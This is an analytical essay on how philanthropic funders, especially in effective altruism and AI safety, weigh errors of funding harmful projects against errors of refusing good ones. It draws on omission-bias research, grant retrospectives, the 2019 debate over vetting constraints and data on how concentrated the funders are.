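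Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this story to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. The NIH gave fairly short grants for specific projects and was unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organization, usually appointed people for five years and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and anyone HHMI dropped still got two more years of funding. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, adjusting for differences in their earlier records.

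The HHMI appointments increased the number of papers by an estimated 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than any they had published before their appointment. Karnofsky would expect this combination of more failures and more large successes. A funder who judged the program after two years would have missed it, because the scientists' output began to pull ahead only after four or five.

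But HHMI chose its scientists carefully. Universities nominated candidates, and a panel then examined their records and plans. HHMI also gave the scientists it chose detailed feedback and generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubted that the model would work far beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues were also unsure how easily the program could grow. The study therefore supports giving carefully chosen people time and freedom more strongly than it supports making quick grants to strangers.

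A flop in this study is also only a paper that few people cite. It wastes some money and time but harms no one, so the results support tolerating failure but don't show how much risk of harm to accept.

A funder can treat the two risks differently. If someone wants $23,000 for a year of study, the possible harm is close to zero, and so is the threshold for *f*/*d*. Almost any screen for harm would lose more than it saves, and EA Funds can reasonably expect a few successes to make up for many such grants that achieve little. A campaign to change national policy on AI could plausibly do severe harm, so a strict check may be justified even if it sometimes stops a good campaign.

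## Harm from funding and harm from refusing: which gets noticed

A funder makes an error of commission when it funds a project that turns out harmful, and an error of omission when it refuses one that would have done good. A grant that achieves nothing counts as neither. Both terms describe results, so a sensible decision can still turn out to be an error of either kind.

Suppose the fund pays for the engineer's group and she antagonizes a legislator. The legislator remembers her name, the meeting has a date, and the fund's website lists the grant, so anyone can trace the damage to the people who approved the funding. Now suppose the fund refuses, and her group would have persuaded the same legislator to sponsor a good law. She stays in her old job. The legislator doesn't know about the briefing that never happened, the fund publishes no list of refusals, and even the engineer can't say what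 would have happened.

### What a funder learns from its own record

| | Project would do good | Project would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Funder pays | Success, usually visible | Error of commission, sometimes visible |
| Funder refuses | Error of omission, rarely visible | Correct refusal, rarely visible |

A funder therefore learns mostly from the top row. Take the earlier example of a fund that accepted 84 of 100 projects worth +1 and 16 of 100 worth −1. It also refused 16 good projects, so it made both errors equally often, but the only errors in its records are the harmful grants. Suppose it reacts by accepting only projects it estimates at above 0.8. It will then fund about 58 good projects and 4 harmful ones. The share of its grants that do harm falls from 16% to about 6%, and anyone reading its reports will think it has improved. But the total value of its grants has fallen from +68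 to +54, because it now refuses 42 good projects.

A refusal can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers. No dataset exists because the language is poorly studied, so the proposal loses to one about English and the language stays poorly studied. The engineer has the same problem if funders want a track record that she can't build without money.

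A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), asked about following up on grants, said the fund was short of time and expected to do so mainly when grantees applied again. A new application gives the fund a strong reason to check carefully, but these checks cover only people it has already funded.

### Whether people blame omissions less

Errors of omission are hard to see, so they would mostly escape blame even if people judged them as harshly as errors of commission. Psychologists have studied another possible reason, omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than the same harm from doing nothing, even when both are easy to see.

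The standard experiment dates from 1990 and appears in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012). Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants answered well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, leaving the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the flu.

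Participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate if they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. They were more reluctant if the danger was confined to a "risk group", even though no test could identify its members and the overall risk was the same.

Another experiment tested whether people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it. A tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent chooses it unprompted. Ten of 33 participants thought recommending it was worse, and nobody thought silence was worse, so about two-thirds saw no moral difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the test with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version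 of the story. Across this story and one about a dishonest witness, participants still rated harm by action as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation.

The vaccine results are less secure. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. A clear majority in both groups said they would. They argued that the questions in earlier studies had made reluctance look more common than it was. In their data, people chose the option they expected to regret less, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

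*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average omission effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77 and some sign that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. So a grantmaker may feel little pull toward refusal when thinking only about the project, but more when thinking about who will judge the result. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in people's own choices about generosity, but it describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban that fits this pattern. Participants dividing money were more likely to leave a selfish default in place when someone else could punish them.

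None of these experiments tested grantmakers, whose job is to choose, and people may expect more of them than of a bystander. The meta-analysis found some indication that a person's role matters, but it included too few studies to be sure. Action may also earn more credit than inaction when the result is good. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students about investors who either switched shares or kept them. When both investors got the worse of two possible results, 68% of the students thought the one who had kept their shares would feel better. When both got the better result, 55% to 58% thought the one who had switched would feel better, though that difference was not statistically significant. A funder can likewise boast about a grant that succeeds, which gives it some reason to take risks.

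### The comparison with drug approval

People often compare cautious funders with drug regulators. A regulator that approves a harmful drug faces an inquiry, and the injured patients can be identified, but when it delays a drug that would have saved lives, the relatives of those who died may never know the drug existed. Similarly, Baron and Ritov noted that drug companies were legally liable for harm from their vaccines, even well-made compulsory ones, but not for harm caused by failing to produce a vaccine.

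Refusals sometimes bring credit. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, and President Kennedy later gave her a medal. People could see that she had been right because the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it.

Drug regulation is a poor comparison for philanthropy in several ways. A regulator has trial results before it decides, and a delayed drug usually reaches patients in the end, so researchers can estimate how many people died because of the delay. Nobody can run such a trial of the engineer's group, and if she gives up, there will be no later results. Patients can also campaign for a drug, as people with AIDS did in the 1980s, whereas the people her group might protect have never heard of her. But a fund's refusal does not bind other funders, so she may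 still find the money.

Harm from a bad grant is often harder to see than harm from a drug. An injured patient has medical records, but if the engineer makes a bad impression, the legislator's staff may stop answering emails from anyone in the field.

### Refusals that came to light

A funder that refuses a project can usually see what it missed only if someone else funds the project. Manifold's co-founder could point to two mistaken refusals because ACX Grants had backed the company. Manifold's survival shows that the funders who refused underestimated it as a business, but it doesn't show how much good the company has done.

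Robert Miles's videos are a better-documented example. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave him $39,000 to explain AI safety on YouTube, where his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The fund manager who recommended the grant knew of no one else working on the long-term future who had put as much effort into learning to make good videos. The fund also wanted to learn whether this kind of outreach worked. The nine videos Miles made in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, and ARM Fund now considers the grant one of the team's better ones. If the LTFF had shared other funders' doubts and refused the grant, those funders might have gone on believing that such videos were a poor investment. But Miles already had viewers and about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so he might have continued on a smaller scale.

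In a near miss involving possible harm that Linch Zhang posted about in 2023, another funder paid an applicant with minor warning signs before Zhang had finished checking. Zhang later followed up, was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true, and took the case as an example of how damaging too much caution can be. But one good outcome is weak evidence that the worry was unreasonable, since a project with a 20% chance of doing harm will turn out fine four times in five.

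Such stories are a biased sample, because rejected founders mostly talk about the rejection only if they later succeed. The known cases are also the ones in which refusal did the least harm, because the money came from somewhere else. The worst errors of omission would be cases where every funder refused and the founders gave up.

### Harms that nobody traces to a grant

Many harms from funding are as hard to see as harms from refusing. A project that crowds out a better one or gives a field a bad start leaves no injured party to complain. 80,000 Hours says that locking in a poor strategy is hard to notice because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. The harm from refusing a grant is hard to notice for the same reason.

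The career advice also holds that the benefits of growth are usually more tangible than its costs, so people are more likely to overestimate the value of growth than to underestimate it. An organization can count new staff and donations more easily than strain on its managers or the gradual loss of shared norms. 80,000 Hours gives an example of what can happen when people pursue whatever they can measure: after British hospitals began to face a penalty for taking more than four hours to admit patients, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly. It accepts that growing slowly has big costs too.

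Whole research areas may do hidden harm. In a May post in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious AI safety research, and thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Buck Shlegeris replied that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had probably been "pretty bad" for the field because its researchers could have done something else. If Shlegeris is right, funders made a large error of commission through many respectable grants, none of which caused a scandal. Other researchers would say that the same grants were among the field's best.

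Suppose a funder's grants do 100 units of visible good, 10 units of harm in a public scandal, and 30 units of harm that nobody traces to them. The projects it refuses would have done another 40 units of good. The funder would count +90 from its records, but its grants are worth +60. The untraced harm is a reason to fund less, while the good lost through refusals is a reason to fund more, and nobody has measured either.

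However, the two biases may affect different projects. The visible benefits of growth belong to existing organizations, while the good lost through refusals would mostly have come from people without an organization. A funder could therefore be both too generous to established grantees and too strict with newcomers. The balance also depends on the project. For a year of private study, the unseen loss from refusing is probably larger than the unseen harm from funding, but for a national media campaign the harm could easily be larger.

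### Attempts to measure outcomes

In 2021 Nuño Sempere reviewed LTFF grants from November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched the internet for each grantee and judged the grant mainly by its own stated purpose.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
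| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. The grants he knew least about were larger on average than the rest. He also found that some grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better.

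Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The table doesn't show how large the successes were, so it can't settle this. Another commenter pointed out that one grant could have produced 99% of the total impact. The table also has no category for harm and leaves out applicants the fund refused, so it provides little evidence about either kind of error.

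The executive director of EA Funds welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any such evaluation that got enough votes on the EA Forum. But in 2023 Zhang still listed retrospective evaluation among the things the LTFF wanted to do when it had more staff.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch multiplied the minutes people spent watching a channel by three weights, for the importance of the audience, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how far he agreed with that message. The last weight runs from −1 to 1, so a channel can count as harmful. He estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million over ten years and been watched for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar before weighting.

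The weights matter a lot. Abramovitch weighted Miles's audience at 12 and another channel's at 4, partly because some people said Miles had influenced their careers. Another creator objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest. The same creator said data errors had put his own channel at 18 weighted minutes per dollar when the correct figure was 389. If a funder can misjudge a finished, public project by a factor of 20, it will probably misjudge one that never started by even more.

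The latest public request for lessons also focuses on grants that went ahead. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (November 2026), Young asked what mistakes grantmakers had made in 2022 and which grants had been the most harmful, but he did not specifically ask which good projects they had refused.

### What following up near misses would show

No effective altruist funder appears to have published a systematic follow-up of the people it rejected. The easiest group to study would be applicants who just missed the threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund published lists of their projects, but disguised each one and sometimes combined up to three applications into one entry, so outsiders can't find out what became of them, though EA Funds should be able to.

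Suppose the threshold is 2.5. Applications that average 2.4 are probably about as good as those that average 2.6, so any large difference in what the two groups later achieve probably comes from the grant. If the rejected group does nearly as well, the money made little difference, perhaps because other funders stepped in. If most of the rejected applicants gave up while the funded ones did good work, the fund was missing a lot of good work by rejecting applications just below the threshold. The LTFF raised its threshold in 2023, which allows another comparison, between projects that scored about 2.7 before the change and projects that scored about 2.7 after it.

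In a small study with 50 applicants on each side, a difference between success rates of 45% and 30% could easily be due to chance. The study would probably also miss the rare large successes that matter most in hits-based giving.

A fund would also learn little about screening for harm from near misses, since projects that grantmakers think harmful usually score far below the threshold. It would instead have to find applicants it rejected as dangerous who then got money elsewhere. Zhang said that many of the rejected projects in the 2023 list of examples later found other backers, so such applicants exist. Someone with access to the files could check how often the harm the LTFF feared actually happened.

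## The 2019 dispute over vetting

Funders sometimes reject a project because they don't have time to evaluate it, rather than because they think it is bad or dangerous. In early 2019, some people in effective altruism suspected that this shortage of time was holding the whole movement back. Its donors had billions of dollars, and talented people were applying to its organizations and failing to get jobs. New organizations should have formed to hire them, but few did.

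### What more money, people or evaluators would change

A funding-constrained field has good projects and capable people but can't pay for them all. A talent-constrained field has money to spare but too few people able to run good projects. A vetting-constrained field has the money and the people but too few evaluators to judge which projects deserve support.

Suppose a fund can afford 40 grants a year and receives 60 applications, half of them good. Its staff have time to check 20 applications properly, and the fund rejects any they haven't checked, so it makes about 10 grants.

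| Change | Good projects funded |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Twice as much money | 10 |
| Twice as many applications of the same quality | 10 |
| Twice as many evaluators | 20 |
| Three times as many evaluators | 30 |

With three times as many evaluators, the fund supports every good project that applies and still has money left for 10 more. Adding more evaluators would then achieve nothing, because the fund would be talent-constrained.

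An outsider could partly tell these cases apart. A funding-constrained fund spends all its money and turns down projects it has checked and liked. A talent-constrained fund has unspent money and evaluators with spare time. A vetting-constrained fund has unspent money and a long queue of projects waiting to be evaluated.

### The case for a shortage of evaluators

The March 2019 post *EA is vetting-constrained* estimated that at least 10 to 20 budding organizations could put the idle money and people to work. Its author knew at least five founders of such organizations, but called the whole argument a personal impression and asked readers to prove it wrong.

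The post offered two explanations for why these organizations weren't getting funded. The "high standards" hypothesis was that grantmakers thought the new organizations weren't good enough and would cause damage, perhaps by lowering the movement's prestige with universities and governments. The "vetting bottleneck" hypothesis was that grantmakers didn't know whether the organizations were good enough and lacked the staff to find out in time, so they held off or gave the money to an established group. The author expected both to be partly true.

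Most of the evidence was anecdotal. One startup reached the interview stage with a grantmaker, was turned down, and pressed for a reason. The grantmaker said it lacked the expertise to evaluate projects on existential risk and so relied more on references. Another startup contacted at least four grantmakers, and three of them deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, but still hadn't given one when the post appeared. It had told the startup it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

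Neither startup was told that its project was bad, which is better explained by a vetting bottleneck than by high standards. But a long delay can also be a polite refusal, and two startups are a small sample. The post also quoted 80,000 Hours, which had said that donors were holding back partly because there were too few grantmakers to vet projects. The same passage cited a lack of qualified leaders as another reason, which would make the field talent-constrained.

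The author's best argument, a more general one, was that EA Funds seemed to give most of its money to safe, established organizations, and that it would be very surprising if every one of them used an extra dollar better than every new one. This is hard to dispute, but it implies only that some new organizations deserved money, not how many.

### Replies from people who made grants

The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up the effective altruism movement, replied with figures from the fund's first open application round, which had just taken place. The fund had found all its earlier grantees through personal contacts. It received significantly fewer applications than expected, and the manager could have spent more time on each. It funded about a quarter of them. About half were clearly not good enough, and the rest were borderline. The manager often investigated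 the borderline cases further, but this only confirmed the first impression. The manager concluded that the real shortage was of mentoring and active outreach to potential founders. Asked again a year later, the manager said all of this was "sadly still true" and that the fund received only about 12 applications per round.

Judging by the signs above, the Meta Fund was not vetting-constrained. But it could have received few applications even if there were many potential founders. Strangers might not have thought to apply to a fund that had always paid people it knew, and warnings about accidental harm may have discouraged others.

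Another commenter thought the funds might have been more cautious earlier simply because Nick Beckstead, who had managed both the Meta Fund and the LTFF, didn't have enough time. Both funds had moved somewhat toward less established groups since new managers took over. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes a similar bet that Open Philanthropy made that year, a $250,000 grant to a side project by some students. The project's first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time.

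Kulveit agreed that vetting was scarce, especially for work on the long-term future. He wrote in *Request for comments* (2019) that funders trusted certain groups to do certain things but lacked the capacity to vet newer and riskier ideas. He thought even competent teams could do great harm in ways that are hard to notice, so he wanted experts to examine the plan itself.

Kulveit and the Meta Fund's manager may both have been right, because funds differed in how much staff time they had. The LTFF later had only about three hours per application, while the Meta Fund had time to spare.

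Brendon, who ran a network of donors called the EA Angel Group, was less worried. In five years of watching effective altruist projects, he had not seen many that were clearly harmful. Kulveit answered that Brendon could be right about the obvious risks of all those projects and still be missing the largest part of their expected value. Brendon's record is good evidence that obvious harm is not frequent, but it is weak evidence against rare, hidden harm. If one project in a hundred does enormous harm, someone who has looked at 50 has probably never seen one, or may have seen one without recognizing it.

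### How a shortage of staff becomes a reason to refuse

The "high standards" and "vetting bottleneck" hypotheses describe problems that make each other worse, though it is easy to treat the hypotheses as rivals. Suppose 100 projects apply to a fund. Ninety would each do 1 unit of good, and ten would do harm. The staff can check only 20, but they never misjudge a project they check. They must still decide what to do with the other 80.

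| | Each harmful project does 5 units of harm | Each harmful project does 20 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of an unchecked project | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Best policy for unchecked projects | Fund all 80 | Refuse all 80 |
| Good projects refused | 0 | 72 |
| Total value of grants | +50 | +18 |
| Gain from checking 20 more projects | +10 | +18 |

Nine projects in ten are good in both columns, and the staff are equally busy. The columns differ only in how much harm the worst projects do. Once each of those does more than 9 units of harm, an unchecked project does more harm than good on average, so the fund should refuse it even though it is probably good. The fund then turns down 72 good projects without finding anything wrong with them.

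A warning about severe harm can therefore lead a fund to refuse more projects even when no one has learned anything new about a particular project. It also makes each additional evaluator more valuable. An understaffed fund makes grants too freely when it expects only mild harm and refuses too many projects when it expects severe harm.

Suppose the engineer is one of the 72. The fund could truthfully tell her either that it considered her project too risky or that it didn't have time to look at it. She would draw very different conclusions from each. If she has well-known referees, the fund may use them as a quick substitute for checking her plan, but if she has none, her application stays unchecked.

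A fund can also reduce the harm a project might do. It could pay the engineer to prepare her briefings and try them out on former legislative staff before she meets anyone in office. This helps only if it reduces the possible harm more than the possible benefit. If it halved both, the average unchecked project would still do more harm than good. A trial on former staff probably does reduce the harm more, since a poor briefing would do little damage there and she could fix it before meeting officials.

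### Kulveit's evaluation platform

Kulveit had written about the movement's unused talent in an earlier post, *What to do with people?* He thought effective altruism could grow by creating new networks of people and extending existing ones. *EA is vetting-constrained*, which was partly a response, accepted that a large problem needs a hierarchy, in which one person splits it up and delegates the parts to others, who may do the same. But nobody can delegate well without knowing who is capable. To judge this, companies review their employees' performance and academics rely on prestige, while effective altruism relied on a few organizations' hiring and a few grantmakers' judgment.

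Kulveit then proposed a platform to give people feedback on their project ideas. Each idea would go through six steps:

1. Someone spends about 15 minutes screening out dangerous information and clearly unsuitable ideas.
2. Two reviewers spend two to five hours each, one writing about the idea's problems and the other about its benefits.
3. The idea and both reviews appear anonymously on the EA Forum for about a week of public comment.
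4. A panel spends about 90 minutes rating the idea.
5. More senior people discuss any case on which the panel disagrees.
6. The platform publishes the result.

One reviewer had the job of finding faults, so nobody would have to feel rude for doing so. A possible second stage would assess the team, so that the platform could tell someone that an idea was good but that they weren't the right person for it. A good review came with no promise of money. Kulveit thought founders gave too much weight to feedback from potential funders, and wanted to keep feedback separate from funding.

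The first four steps take roughly 6 to 12 hours per idea. Even at 12 hours, one person could review 20 budding organizations in about six weeks. So if the estimate in *EA is vetting-constrained* was right, either the shortage could be fixed with little work or something other than working hours was scarce.

Habryka, of the LTFF, said that in his experience, 90% of the time a fund needs a five-minute judgment from one specific person far more than a long review. This suggests that reviewers' hours weren't the main problem. An assigned reviewer who knows nothing about the subject would have to spend many hours learning it first. Habryka wanted all the evaluators to see every proposal and comment on the ones they already knew something about.

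He also thought the platform would be slow and opaque. He calculated that the first round would take volunteers 75 to 160 hours, not counting the panel's time. The reviewers would work mostly in private and publish in one batch, so outsiders couldn't see whether the time was well spent, and mistakes in the process might take months to correct. He expected reviewers to misunderstand most proposals, as he had often seen at the LTFF, and to spend hours arguing against a project nobody had suggested. He doubted that anyone could judge ideas separately from teams, since he thought a project's value depended on the team nine times out of ten. He suggested trying a well-moderated forum thread first, and thought the LTFF might offer about $20,000 to encourage reviews there.

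Kulveit replied that the forum already had open discussion, and that people often voted a weak proposal down without explaining what was wrong with it. Reading the forum also took up people's time. He thought it would be easier to start with a strict process and loosen it than to start with a loose one and tighten it. He also doubted that the forum users who happened to show up would notice a hidden danger.

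Habryka's thread would probably have suited most projects better, because the most useful comment is often that someone has already tried the idea, which anyone who knows can point out in a minute. It would have worked worst for the few projects that worried Kulveit most. For example, if another group were quietly working with the engineer's legislators, someone who knew about it could hardly say so in a public thread.

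Kulveit planned to test the platform on about ten ideas, starting within two weeks. He later added a note that a second version of the proposal was likely, but no test results appear to have followed. One commenter had expected this, saying that most volunteer projects of this kind never get going and that someone else thinks of the same idea six months later. In September 2021, another team launched EA Impact CoLabs, a site seeking projects and volunteers, and comments on the announcement linked to Kulveit's proposal.

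### More money than evaluators in 2026

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published in August 2026. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Hazell guessed that only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each directs $17 million to $33 million on average.

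In two and a half years of making grants at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait longer than they should have, mostly because there weren't enough people to evaluate them. His account is better evidence than the anecdotes of 2019 because he saw the decisions from inside. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year. But Hazell, Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours were all encouraging people to become grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

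The Meta Fund's reply also has a recent counterpart. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the organization's technical AI safety funding. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

These two shortages now overlap, because the same staff both evaluate projects and look for new ones. Jake Mendel, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, says he spends most of his time trying to bring in better proposals. Hazell reported in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving had paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active search. It has also started *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. If good unsolicited proposals are rare, active search is a sensible use of scarce time.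 But pausing the open call disadvantages someone like the engineer, whose plan would probably have come under AI governance and whom no grantmaker has thought of approaching.

Unvetted projects remain a danger. 80,000 Hours spoke to grantmakers who regretted some grants they considered actively harmful, including grants for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. It gave no names or numbers, so outsiders can't tell how common such grants are.

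Stan reported that Berger expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger compared to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. His projection depended on two share listings, and Anthropic has since completed one of them. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

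Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion did, the field would have another $2 billion a year. At the present $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker, it would need 60 to 120 more grantmakers, about twice as many as it has now. But Muehlhauser thinks a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could plausibly move over $100 million in the first year, and at that rate 20 would be enough. The easiest way to move that much is to make large grants to organizations the funder already knows, which would leave newcomers with the same complaint as in 2019.

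Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, is one attempt to use evaluators' time more efficiently, and has decided its first round of grants. Its evaluators also scout for new projects. Unlike Kulveit's proposal, it ties evaluators' judgments directly to funding. This gives funders a stronger reason to use it, but also gives applicants a stronger reason to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

Funders can also add evaluators by regranting, which means giving individuals a budget to distribute at their discretion. The FTX Future Fund did this in 2022 and kept the regrantors' names private to avoid distorting relationships in the community. Young wrote in November 2026 that freewheeling regranting might be coming back. He had heard that some groups of friends used to perform for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor gave money to people they found attractive. Austin Chen, whose platform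 Manifund names its regrantors publicly, replied that the major errors of 2022 were errors of omission. Neither gave verifiable examples. Regranting allows more projects to be considered, but fewer people review each one, so it suits small grants with little potential for harm better than policy campaigns.

The money may also not last. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions that Chen wrote for an AI safety strategy summit and shared a month later, in November 2026, for the EA Forum's Funding Strategy Week. The first is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose a large share of their value or revenue, perhaps 80%, within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the field's main sources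 of money could all shrink together. Organizations founded during the boom would then compete for renewals, and funders would have to refuse projects they had already checked and liked. Another person he consulted thought this might matter less than it sounds, because money would then be worth much less to the field.

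## Whether a few funders hold a veto

Someone who thinks a funder has misjudged her project can try another one, but critics say that in AI safety this seldom helps. They make five connected claims:

- A few funders supply most of the money.
- The people who work there know one another and ask one another about applicants.
- When one funder refuses a project, the others therefore tend to refuse it too.
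- So a few people can stop a project that somebody else would have backed.
- The money goes instead to groups those people already know.

### Three meanings of "veto"

People who complain of a veto may mean any of three things. A funder may refuse to spend its own money, which stops a project only if nobody else will pay. It may advise other donors not to give, though they can ignore the advice. Or other funders may wait to see what it does and copy it, as three grantmakers did in one of the anecdotes from 2019, so it can stop a project without meaning to.

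Projects that a large donor refuses to fund are sometimes recommended to other funders. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-center work on AI policy. According to lukeprog, Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other funders, and was short of promising projects rather than money for them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the organization can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, but if its estimate is even roughly right, a refusal by the field's largest donor is weak evidence about a project's quality.

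### How concentrated the money is

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, estimates how much each main funder gives to AI safety. Its figures are rough, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 226 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | not known |
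| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 89 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | not known |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 234 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 0 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 0 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | 0 |

Two smaller funds, the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), add roughly $13 million a year. With them included, Coefficient Giving's share was about 72% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Economists often express concentration as the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. By that measure, the field had the equivalent of slightly fewer than two funders in 2025 and slightly fewer than three in 2026.

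The critics are therefore right about the money. But the engineer needs only a small part of it, so her concern is how many funders might say yes. In 2025, Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving, though its average grant was about $26,000 and Coefficient Giving's was about $1.8 million. Coefficient Giving made 39% of the grants from the four funders with known counts. The money available outside Coefficient Giving is also growing, from about $150 million in 2025 to nearly $800 million in 2026. But most of the increase is at Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and neither is an obvious place for an unknown founder to start.

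### What more funders would change

In a hypothetical case, each funder backs a good project with probability 30% and a harmful one with probability 5%. If *n* funders judge independently and any one of them can fund a project alone, a project that each backs with probability *p* is funded with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Independent funders | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
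|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

Going from one funder to five gets 53 more of every 100 good projects funded, along with about 18 more of every 100 harmful ones. If good and harmful projects are equally common, this is worthwhile as long as a harmful project does less than three times as much harm as a good one does good.

The benefit of adding a funder shrinks as the number of funders grows, because most good projects already have a backer. Going from five funders to ten raises a good project's chance of being funded by 14 percentage points and a harmful project's by more than 17. If the two kinds are equally common and equal in size, the sixth funder still does more good than harm, but the seventh doesn't. When Jonas Vollmer ran EA Funds, he thought the best number of large donors for the movement might be three to five, and put the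 actual number at one to three. He gave no calculation, and the model's result depends on its assumptions, but both suggest that a field can have too many funders as well as too few.

All of this assumes that funders judge independently. If five funders share the same information and tastes, they all say yes or all say no, so a good project's chance of funding stays at 30% and a harmful one's at 5%, the same as with a single funder. If they decide together half the time and independently the other half, the chances are 57% and 14%.

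### The debate over central funding

This worry predates the present funders. When the Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds in 2017, a commenter who raised money for projects noticed that donors were leaving their decisions to the new funds. The commenter now had a single place to apply, but nobody to appeal to if the managers made a mistake. "It's all or nothing," the commenter wrote. Kerry Vaughan, who worked on EA Funds, defended central funding but shared the concern that the funds could become a single point of failure. The LTFF stayed small, however, and people came to worry about Open Philanthropy instead.

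*Issues with centralised grantmaking* made the general case in 2022 that funders who judge applicants by the same signs all miss the same people. Grantmakers can't know everything, so they reasonably rely on signs such as a recommendation from someone they know, an impressive background, and a plan that fits their own view of the problem. The post compares funders to antivirus programs. Two programs that each catch 90% of viruses together catch 99% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 90% if they miss the same viruses.

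The comparison leaves out false alarms. If each program wrongly flags 5% of harmless files, two unrelated programs together flag nearly 10%. Stefan Schubert, a researcher on effective altruism, raised the equivalent problem for grants. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, he said, having more funders makes it more likely that someone will pay for a harmful project. He added that centralization depends on how much funders talk to one another as well as how many there are, and he thought it too early to rule out that fairly centralized funding is best.

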